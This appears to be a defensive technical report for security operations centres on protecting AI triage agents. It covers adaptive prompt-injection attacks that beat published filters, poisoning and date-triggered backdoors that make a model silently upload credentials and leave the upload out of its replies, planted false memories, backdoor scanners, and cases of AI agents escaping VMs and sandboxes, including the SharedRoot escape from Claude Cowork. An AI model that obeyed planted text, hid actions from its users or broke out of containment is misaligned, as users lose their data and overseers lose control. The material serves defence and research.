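
### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested what happens when attackers do this systematically. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, ten mainly against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. In each attack, a program or a person proposed a batch of texts, scored the results and used the most promising texts to write the next batch.

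The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later ran fixed attacks on several of the same defences. The first two columns below are their averages over five attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The last column comes from Nasr and colleagues, who used other models, so only the large differences mean much.

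| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33% | 44% | |
| Spotlighting | Marks off outside text | 29% | 43% | Over 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 17% | 49% | Over 95% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 10% | 26% | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 3% | 34% | 71% |
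| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 4% | 38% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in attacks on classifiers, the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. An outsider may lack these advantages. A SOC rarely gives outsiders such feedback, but they can download an open classifier and practise on their own copy. Attackers can also do well without knowing how a defence works, as they did against MELON with a 76 per cent success rate.

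More than 500 people took part in a competition, and on a selected set of scenarios they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69 per cent for the automated search. A defence that survives an automated search may therefore still fail against people. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which made up most of the injections that Google found on the web.

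### Adversarial training and repeated attacks

A developer can also change the model itself. In adversarial training, the developer collects attacks that work and retrains the model to ignore them. People can't write enough attacks by hand, so developers train a second model to generate them and reward it for each one that works.

He and colleagues tested whether an attack generator that succeeds more often produces a better defence. They ran two generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282. They retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40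 tasks, but the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in only 11.

He and colleagues think PISmith mostly repeated itself. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can reuse it on other tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features that encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could meet its variety measure by changing capital letters.

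That explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence that more examples can weaken a defence. He and colleagues report the same pattern in three of four set-ups. In two of those three, the difference was only one or two tasks out of 40, and the collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671). In the fourth, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks did slightly better. Even a gap of 19 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the tasks were independent. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them, so the rates describe known weak spots. It is safer to conclude that the number of attacks in a training set is a poor guide to the defence it will produce.

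PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards new techniques. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and a program condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of techniques. A grader then rates, from 0 to 1, how fully the dictionary explains each new attack. If the attack works, the generator receives a bonus of 1 minus that rating, so the bonus for rewording a known trick is close to zero. On Qwen3-4B this produced 8,299 attacks, the largest collection. Retraining with the same method as before gave a worst-case rate of 20 per cent, compared with 47.5 and 27.5 per cent earlier. A large collection therefore does no harm if its attacks are varied enough.

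The retraining also has to keep the model from giving up whenever something looks suspicious. A standard reward is 1 if the model completes the user's task without following the planted text, and 0 otherwise. Quitting and obeying the attacker both earn 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes. PIPETTE has the model check in its reasoning, before it acts, whether the material it has just read contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. PIPETTE also scores each token by comparing how likely the model is to produce it when told to ignore the planted text and when told to obey it.

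After this training, fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time. The share of tasks the model completed rose from 44 to 58 per cent under attack and from 62 to 65 per cent without an attack. Adaptive attacks with about 250 attempts per task succeeded on 0 to 10 per cent of tasks across three other models. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of two search methods hijacked 37 of 40 tasks before the training and 4 afterwards.

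These adaptive tests were probably too easy. The stronger search method comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose version broke an earlier trained defence, Meta-SecAlign, 96 per cent of the time. When He and colleagues ran the method against Meta-SecAlign, it succeeded in only 5 of 40 tasks. Their attacking model had 4 billion parameters, and the search hijacked their target, a small Llama model, in only 7 of 40 tasks even with no defence. They also gave the search no information about how PIPETTE works. A stronger attacker who knew about the two checks might do much better.

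PIPETTE would also help a SOC less than its scores suggest. Its tests use assistants for jobs such as email, travel and banking, and count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's task. If a username contains a false claim that an administrator has cleared the event, and the agent believes it, closing the alert is still consistent with the user's request, so the check on planned actions would allow it.

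### Scores from the developers

Developers train their own models to resist injection and report the results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these rates from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5:

| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
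| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The scores date from July 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since. According to TechFeed, the benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Anthropic may have known better than its competitors what the benchmark would test, though the institutes' involvement makes the comparison more credible. If the 15 attempts come from the fixed set of 1,130, the scores don't cover an attacker who keeps rewriting a text until it works on Opus 5.

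A model's resistance to attack can vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attackers' success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. A SOC should therefore test a model on the kind of logs the SOC handles before relying on a score from coding or web browsing.

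The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded when Opus 5 controlled a browser in 129 test scenarios. Even if the scenarios are independent, this result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.8 per cent, so "solved" is too strong. The improvement still looks real, since the attack success rate within 15 attempts is less than half as high for Opus 5 as for Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark.

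Meta also publishes figures for LlamaFirewall, a separate set of filters. VentureBeat reports that the filters cut the success rate of attacks in a public test from 17.6 per cent to 1.75 per cent. One of the filters is a version of PromptGuard, the classifier that adaptive attacks beat more than 90 per cent of the time, so attackers who adapt may soon succeed more often than the test suggests.

### Deleting the proof of the intrusion

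Filters can prevent agents from completing tasks when they withhold what they flag. In one of He and colleagues' tests, attackers imitated the markers that separate messages in a chat. PromptGuard cut the success rate of these attacks on Qwen3-4B from 46 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But it discarded everything it flagged, including data the agent needed, and the agent completed only 16 per cent of its tasks, compared with 32 per cent without any defence.

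In a SOC, the data a filter discards may be evidence of an attack. Suppose an attacker sends a web request whose address contains an SQL injection followed by planted text. If a filter deletes the whole address because of the planted text, it also deletes the SQL injection. The agent then sees what looks like an ordinary request and may close the alert. A length cap can also cut off the SQL injection if the attacker puts enough padding before it.

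Gazani and colleagues mask only the suspicious phrases, which preserves more of the evidence, and the analyst can see from the markers that somebody tried to influence the model. Investigators may still need the exact wording, for example to find other alerts with the same text or to replay the alert.

A SOC can avoid most of this loss by filtering only the copy that goes to the model. It should keep the original log where neither the filter nor the agent can change it, and run its ordinary detection rules on the original. The SOC can then tell the model that the address matched a SQL injection rule without including the address itself. It can also tell the model that a field was withheld, and why, so that the model doesn't treat the gap as normal.

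Someone still has to read the withheld text when the rules find nothing. Analysts can't read all of it at 1,000 false alarms a day, so the classifier's false-alarm rate limits how much a SOC can withhold.

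## Verifying that the model and its instructions have not been altered

Filters and adversarial training help only if the SOC is running the model and prompt it tested, because an attacker who can change either one doesn't need to get text past a filter.

### What the SOC has to protect

An agent's behaviour depends on its weights (the billions of numbers that a model learns in training), any adapters, the tokenizer and the chat template. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular job, so a malicious adapter can corrupt a sound model's behaviour. The tokenizer splits text into tokens. The chat template combines the system prompt (the owner's standing instructions), the user's request and the tool results into the single text that the model reads. An altered template could add a sentence to every request without changing the weights or the system prompt.

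The rest is mostly plain text, including the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Detection rules determine which alerts the agent sees, so an attacker who deletes the relevant rule doesn't need to fool the agent. The agent also tends to treat claims in its stored memory and in retrieved documents, such as the SOC's written procedures, as true.

Most of these change only when somebody decides to change them, so the SOC can compare them with an approved copy. This comparison doesn't help much with memory, which changes as the agent works.

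### Signing a model and checking the signature

The team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, as OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, points out. Its model-signing specification lets the second team check that it has exactly the files the first team released. The process has four steps:

1. The publisher computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.
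2. The publisher lists the path and hash of every file in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key and puts the signature in a separate file.
4. The organisation that uses the model verifies the signature, then hashes its own copy of the files and compares the results with the manifest.

One signature can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets together, according to OpenSSF. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine but outdated configuration from another.

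Anyone can sign a model, so the organisation also has to check who signed it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a "keyless" method in which a certificate authority ties the signing key to the publisher's identity and a public log records the signature. The organisation states which identity it expects and rejects signatures from anyone else, even valid ones. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make, which could reveal a stolen account.

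An intruder can also change the files after the download, so the SOC should keep them in storage that the agent can't write to and verify them every time the agent loads them. It should also record which version it approved. Otherwise an attacker could substitute an older release with a valid signature and a known weakness.

Many people run copies of popular models that volunteers or companies have compressed to fit on ordinary machines. Compression changes the weight files, so the original publisher's signature no longer applies. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) warn in *SilentCall* that whoever makes the compressed copy could add a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A SOC that follows Hugging Face's advice to keep a model ready on its own machines can avoid this problem by verifying the original files and compressing them itself.

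The SOC can sign its own prompts, rules and procedures in the same way. The agent's software can check the hash of tool descriptions from an outside server at each connection, and wait for approval if it has changed.

### File formats, build records and hardware

Some model files can run code when a program loads them. The best-known example is pickle, an older Python format, because loading a pickle file means following instructions stored in it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in model files from hidden behaviour in the weights, and recommends malware scanning as the first line of defence against such code. The safetensors format prevents this kind of attack because it holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but a backdoored model works just as well in safetensors as in pickle. Some models also come with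 their own loading code, which the SOC should review or refuse to run.

A build record, or build provenance, is a signed statement of how somebody produced a file. For software, it names the source code, the build system and the other inputs. For a model, it could name the base model, the training data and the training code. This would help an investigator find every model trained on a dataset that turned out to be malicious. But outsiders can rarely repeat a large training run and get identical weights, so they mostly have to trust the publisher that the record is accurate.

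An intruder who controls the computer running these checks could make them all report success. Hardware attestation makes this harder by providing signed evidence of which software is loaded. As the machine starts, a chip records the hash of each piece of software before it runs. The SOC's verifier, on another machine, sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the recorded hashes, using a key that its manufacturer has certified. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old reply. If the hashes match the approved values, the verifier releases the agent's credentials. This process covers the model and the prompt only if the software that loads them adds their hashes to the record.

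Attestation describes what the machine loaded, so it can miss an attack on the running program. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from current server processors with cheap equipment. The attack required physical access to the machine, but most SOCs are more likely to face a remote intruder.

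### Models behind an API

A SOC that reaches its model only through a provider's API doesn't have the weights, so it can't hash them, check their signature or scan them for backdoors. It can still verify the system prompt, tool descriptions, procedures and memory that it sends with each request. It can also request a dated version of the model instead of a name that always points to the newest, and log the version that the provider reports with each answer. That log is useful after an incident, but it only records what the provider claims to have run.

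If the same model is available for download, the SOC can check statistically whether the provider is serving it unaltered by sending the same prompts to the hosted and downloaded versions and comparing the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to Llama models sold by commercial providers and found that 11 of 31 services gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's published weights. The cause may have been as innocent as compression to save money, but customers who had tested the published weights would have been using a slightly different model.

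Providers could run their models on attested hardware and let customers check the attestations. A customer would still need to know which hash to expect. If the weights are secret, an unfamiliar hash is informative only if the provider has committed to it beforehand.

### The Amazon Q extension: harmful instructions from the right publisher

In July 2025, Amazon published a malicious version of its Q Developer extension, which adds an AI coding agent to a popular code editor. An attacker had used an overly permissive GitHub token to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then built that code into version 1.84.0 and delivered it through the official marketplace, where the extension had nearly a million installations. The code was supposed to start the agent with an instruction to wipe the user's files and delete their cloud resources. According to Amazon's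 security bulletin, it did no damage because a syntax error kept it from running.

A customer who checked the signature, the hash and the build record would have found nothing wrong, because Amazon had built and released this version from its own repository. A valid signature proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher knew what was in it or that the contents are safe.

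Amazon could have caught the change by requiring a second person to approve it. Customers who review updates could have compared the new version with the previous one, where a new plain-text instruction to delete everything is easy to recognise. Trying the update on a disposable machine first would have been less useful, since the code didn't run. A waiting period before updates would have helped only if it was longer than the several days this version stayed available.

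### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

People can't check a model's weights for changes by reading them, as they can with its instructions. An attacker may not need access to the model to alter its weights, because developers train on text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that text an attacker would have to write. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

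Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by several hundred random tokens. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack did not need more poisoned documents to work on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

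A backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish would be enough to stop a SOC's agent from analysing any alert that contained the trigger. The result is less certain for the models a SOC would use, because those are often much larger than 13 billion parameters and developers train them further before release. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a related backdoor that switched the model's language to German slowly weakened. They also assumed that the poisoned documents would reach the training set, but a developer's data filters might well remove pages of random tokens.

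Pallakonda and colleagues studied a backdoor that would be more useful to an attacker who publishes a model. They fine-tuned two small Qwen models on conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands. In the poisoned copies of these conversations, the system date was in 2026 and the assistant ran an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The fine-tuned models ran the extra command on at least 99.6 per cent of requests when the date was in 2026. At the standard setting, their replies never mentioned the upload, whereas the original model mentioned it in over 90 per cent of its replies when shown the same command and its result. The backdoored models had learned to omit the upload simply because the replies in the training conversations didn't mention it.

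The altered version of the larger Qwen model had an average score across 18 standard benchmarks within 0.6 percentage points of the original's, so a SOC that chose the model for its scores would have had no warning that it had been altered.

In a further 161 training runs, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. The difference from the 250 documents in the other study isn't surprising, since the tasks and the stage of training differed. In both studies, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, so adding clean data is not a reliable defence.

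This should worry a SOC that fine-tunes a model on its own past alerts, because outsiders write part of those alerts. An attacker could send 1,000 harmless requests that all contain an unusual phrase. Analysts would correctly mark them as harmless, and the model might learn to treat any alert containing the phrase as harmless. Neither study tested this, and in a later attack the other evidence in the alert might outweigh the phrase. Still, limiting how many training examples come from any one source is an easy precaution.

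### Scanning the weights for backdoors

The best-tested scanner of 2026 comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text under 510 different settings. It collects strings that recur in the output and tries pieces of them as triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable and change what it would otherwise have written. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs and flags the model if any of the top ten changes its answers enough.

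It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed response and 5 of 6 that insert security flaws into code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the cases it missed, the trigger either didn't emerge from the collected strings or didn't reach the top ten.

The 41 models differ in size, base model and training method, but they all have the same trigger and the same response. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner works across models, but weak evidence that it works across backdoors. The researchers also wrote separate tests for repetitive answers and for insecure code. To find a backdoor that makes a model close alerts, someone would probably have to write a test that uses alerts.

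Zero false alarms in 13 is compatible with a true rate as high as 25 per cent. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, most alarms would be false if backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner catches 88 per cent of them, it would flag about 11 models in every 1,000, and on average fewer than one of those would have a backdoor. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives a reason to expect false alarms from any search for unknown backdoors. A request to respond in Spanish changes a model's output just as a trigger does, and only the owner's intentions distinguish the acceptable change from the backdoor.

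Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner's approach on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak signs that it had memorised the poisoned examples. Their alternative is to train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, so the two models disagree most on prompts close to the trigger.

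One of the researchers' backdoors responds to obsessive praise of Harry Potter. On those prompts, the disagreement was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. It was only 7 standard deviations above average for a backdoor that needs both a claim to work for the government and a request for a policy opinion. The method ranks prompts for a person to examine and doesn't decide whether the model is safe. The researchers also added some prompts near the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. A SOC would have to include alerts that resemble the trigger without knowing the trigger.

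Pallakonda and colleagues tested several more checks on their own backdoor:

| Check | What the defender needs | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model with very random output and watch for the malicious command | The weights | The command appeared on 2 to 4 per cent of ordinary requests, and never with a clean model | The researchers knew which command to look for |
| Measure how far the weights have moved from the original model | The original and a clean model trained in the same way | The backdoored models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far | A publisher can lie about the training |
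| Inspect each command before it runs | Only the commands and the conversation | Caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones | All the malicious commands were the same |
| Compare scores on safety benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model trained in the same way | Did not separate backdoored from clean models | The benchmarks don't contain the trigger |

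The random-output check would be much harder for a defender who didn't know the command. The small classifier for dangerous commands wrongly flags about 16 per cent of legitimate ones when used alone, so its false alarms would obscure a leak of 2 to 4 per cent. Inspecting commands looks the most practical because it doesn't depend on finding the trigger, but it gives no protection when the backdoor only changes a verdict.

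Laboratory detection rates may also be too optimistic. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports that older detectors did much worse when the attacker trained the backdoor more or less intensively than in the standard test models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that Microsoft's scanner, tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, can't certify a large frontier model and doesn't inspect the agent's memory or surrounding software.

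### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Better scanners won't remove every limit on detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient test can detect some backdoors. The results concern classifiers, not language models, and what they prove depends on what the defender can see.

Suppose first that the defender can only send inputs to the classifier and read its answers. The attacker takes an honest classifier *h* and builds a backdoored version *h′* that checks every input for a hidden digital signature. If it finds a valid one, it gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it answers as *h* would. The attacker holds the signing key and can add a signature to any input through tiny changes. For every efficient test *D* that outputs 1 for "backdoored", the difference

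|Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h′*) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of the key length. To find an input on which the classifiers differ, the defender would have to forge a signature. The proof therefore assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe. It doesn't cover a defender who can open the classifier and notice the part that checks signatures.

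Their stronger result holds even when the defender can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to some simple learning methods that begin by choosing random features of the input. The attacker draws these features from a secret distribution that looks random, then follows the normal training procedure. For one such method, random Fourier features, telling the secret distribution from the normal one would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

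Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors it was tested on, and neither result shows that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. Nobody has extended the stronger result to a large language model trained in the usual way. But the theorem does mean that a SOC can't conclude from a clean scan, however thorough, that a model from an untrusted publisher has no backdoor. So knowing who trained the model and limiting what it can do remain important even with a good scanner.

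### Memory as an integrity problem

An attacker can get a similar delayed effect without touching the weights by planting a false memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models serving as assistants with long-term memory. They hid text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to try to make the assistant store a false fact about its user. They then checked whether the memory came up in a later conversation and whether the assistant acted on it.

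These results are for false memories meant to change an agent's actions, when the later request was on a related subject. In the first column, the model itself selected what to store.

| Model | Stored the false memory | Memory retrieved later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
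| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

All three steps have to succeed, so the overall rate for Sonnet is roughly 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or 3.7 per cent. Pulipaka and colleagues report rates of 3 to 66 per cent for the whole sequence. Sonnet's resistance came almost entirely from refusing to store the memory, since even Sonnet usually acted on it once it was stored.

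The attack planted the memory on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude in 24 of 25 attempts on each. This is consistent with Sonnet's low rate because the researchers tried only attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment.

With an unrelated request, the memory came up only 13 to 18 per cent of the time. That low rate would do little to protect a SOC, because a phishing email might cause the agent to store a memory that the IT department has approved the email's sender, and this memory would be most likely to come up when the same sender emailed again. The study used general assistants, so the rates for a triage agent could be quite different.

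Better prompts helped some models far more than others. A prompt refined by automated search cut the rate at which Kimi stored false preferences and beliefs from 95 per cent to 6.2 per cent, but an attack adapted to that prompt raised it to 64.6 per cent. Claude and Gemini stored none in either case. Memory design also mattered. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers ran it with the memory set-ups used for Claude and Gemini.

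If the agent's software signs each new memory, the signature protects it from later edits but doesn't show that it was true when written. The SOC also needs to record what the agent was reading when it wrote each memory and who approved it. If the SOC later discovers a malicious email, it can then find and delete every memory that came from that email. Memories that draw on material an outsider could have written should wait for approval, as they do in Microsoft's triage agent, and the analyst should see the source next to the proposed memory. Retrieved procedures need the same controls if many people can edit them.

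In some products, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to store. The approval step has to apply to that program, because instructions to the agent won't control what the program stores.

### Replaying known alerts after each change

Since no inspection can prove that a model is sound, the SOC also has to test what the agent does. It can keep a fixed set of past alerts with known correct answers and run the agent on them after every change to the model, prompt, tools, rules or memory. The set should include real intrusions, false alarms, alerts with planted text and evidence that has caused refusals. During these tests, the tools should return recorded results so that the agent can't affect live systems.

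The test should record every tool call as well as the answer, because a backdoored model like that of Pallakonda and colleagues would give a normal answer. It should also run each alert several times. When the provider controls the model, the SOC should repeat the test on a schedule, because the model may change without notice.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose an update changes the usual verdict on 12 of 300 alerts, and 11 of the 12 go from malicious to benign. If changes in each direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The SOC should hold back the update even though 96 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same.

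Checking the agent's memory also requires running the same alerts twice, once with the current memory and once with an empty one. Verdicts that differ between the two runs depend on stored entries, which an analyst can then check.

A replay can find a backdoor only if the test contains its trigger. Repeating the alerts with the clock set to later years would have exposed the backdoor that depended on the date. Pallakonda and colleagues also suggest varying the surrounding text, the available tools and the randomness of the output. These changes are unlikely to expose a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase that only the attacker knows. The SOC should also keep the test set private, or a malicious publisher could train a model to pass it.

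| Tampering | Check that could catch it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the weights, adapter, tokenizer or chat template after release | Signature and hashes, checked at each loading | An older signed version, unless the SOC records which one it approved |
| Someone hides code in a model file | A format that can't hold code, and a malware scan | Separate loading code that comes with the model |
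| Someone edits the system prompt, a detection rule or a tool description | Comparison with a signed, approved copy | A harmful edit that a reviewer approves |
| An intruder replaces the software on the agent's server | Hardware attestation | An attack on the program after it starts |
| The publisher releases a harmful instruction in an official update | A review of what changed since the last version, and a replay | Code that stays inactive during the test |
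| A provider changes the model behind its API | Version logs and scheduled replays | Changes that affect only alerts unlike those in the test |
| Someone trains a backdoor into the weights | A scanner, varied replays and inspection of each command | A verdict that changes only in response to an unknown trigger |
| An attacker plants a false memory | A source and an approval for each entry, and replays with and without memory | A plausible false entry that an analyst approves |

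## Sandboxes for agents that handle hostile material

No replay or scan can prove that an agent will resist every planted instruction, so a SOC should expect its agent to run something hostile eventually. A sandbox limits the damage, whether the cause is planted text or a backdoor.

### What each layer shares with the host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important difference is whether they share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices for every program. Programs get access to these through system calls. Hostile code that exploits a flaw in a kernel can usually take over everything that kernel controls.

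| Layer | How it works | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The operating system refuses certain requests from one program | The kernel and often most readable files |
| Container | The program gets its own view of files, processes and the network | The kernel |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | An ordinary program answers most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own | The kernel, but through a much narrower interface |
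| Small virtual machine (VM), such as Firecracker's | The program gets a separate kernel, called the guest kernel, and a few virtual devices | The processor and the hypervisor, the software that runs the VM |

Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) describes a test of containers by the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. Models with command-line access had to fetch a file from the host in 18 scenarios. They succeeded where the owner had left a well-known weakness, such as a host folder the container could write to, but solved none of the scenarios that required attacking the kernel.

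That was in March. By August, Dinaburg had reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) that a model specialised in cybersecurity had escaped from an ordinary VM three times. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) adds that Firecracker provided some containment. A SOC may well choose a model with similar skills to analyse malware, so it shouldn't rely on a single layer of containment.

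Stronger isolation slows programs somewhat, but the standard measurements are several years old. Firecracker's developers at Amazon reported in 2020 that a VM could start running an application within 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. In *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), Young, Zhu and colleagues found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long under gVisor and that opening a file took 216 times as long. Google has since reworked how gVisor handles files, so the second figure is probably too high now.

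This overhead matters little for an agent that reviews software. Starting a fresh VM for each of 10,000 packages would add about 21 minutes in total at 125 milliseconds per VM, far less time than a model would need to read the packages. However, a test suite that opens thousands of small files might run noticeably slower under gVisor.

Isolation also makes agents harder to monitor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that EDR software on the host can't inspect what happens inside the VM around Cowork, the company's agent for office work. The VM appears as one opaque process. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but they lose live monitoring. A SOC that puts its own agents in VMs therefore has to record their commands and network requests some other way.

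### Sandboxes in current agent products

Anthropic's post describes a different kind of isolation for each of three products. The row for Codex gives the default settings that Vaughan describes.

| Product | Isolation | What the agent's code can reach by design |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution in claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files that last for one session |
| Claude Code's sandbox | Process restrictions | Reads files on the host, writes only in the workspace, and has no network access by default |
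| Claude Cowork, run locally | VM | The folder the user chooses, a settings folder and approved internet domains |
| Codex | Process restrictions | Writes only in the project folder and has no network access |

Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, because the agent no longer has to ask before doing things that the sandbox makes safe. But a process outside the sandbox decides whether to restrict each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that planted text or a tired user can get that process to run a command without restrictions.

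Cowork's first version avoided this by running the whole agent inside the VM, where nothing had the authority to grant an exception. But any failure during VM startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out of the VM and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, since the VM still confines the code the agent runs. That is reasonable as long as the program outside has no other way to run commands.

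### SharedRoot: the host's disk inside the guest

According to Anthropic's post, the chosen folder and the settings folder are the only parts of the host visible inside Cowork's VM. In July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI showed that this was true only for ordinary users of the VM. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that Cowork had mounted the Mac's entire disk inside the VM, with write access, in a place that only root, the account with full control of the VM's Linux system, could open.

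The agent normally ran as an ordinary user. In the SharedRoot demonstration, it used a known flaw in the guest's Linux kernel to become root. It could then use the logged-in user's access to read and change files across the Mac, including cloud credentials, without a permission prompt.

The hypervisor worked throughout, but the guest kernel failed as a boundary. That failure mattered only because the designers had relied on the kernel to hide a disk that the agent never needed. If Cowork had mounted only the chosen folder, becoming root would not have given the agent access to any other files on the Mac.

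Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 people were running Cowork locally on Macs. Its researchers started the escape by sending the agent a short message, so the demonstration doesn't show how often text planted in a document would have the same effect.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix because, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), the flaw was in Linux, not Cowork, and adopting the Linux fix would solve the problem. Techzine notes that Linux developers had fixed it in mid-June, about five weeks before Accomplish AI published its findings. The researchers reply that similar Linux flaws appear regularly, and each new one would open the same path to the disk. Their argument is stronger, because a smaller mount would also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. Cowork now runs in the cloud by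 default, which keeps the Mac out of reach, but people who choose to run it locally are still exposed.

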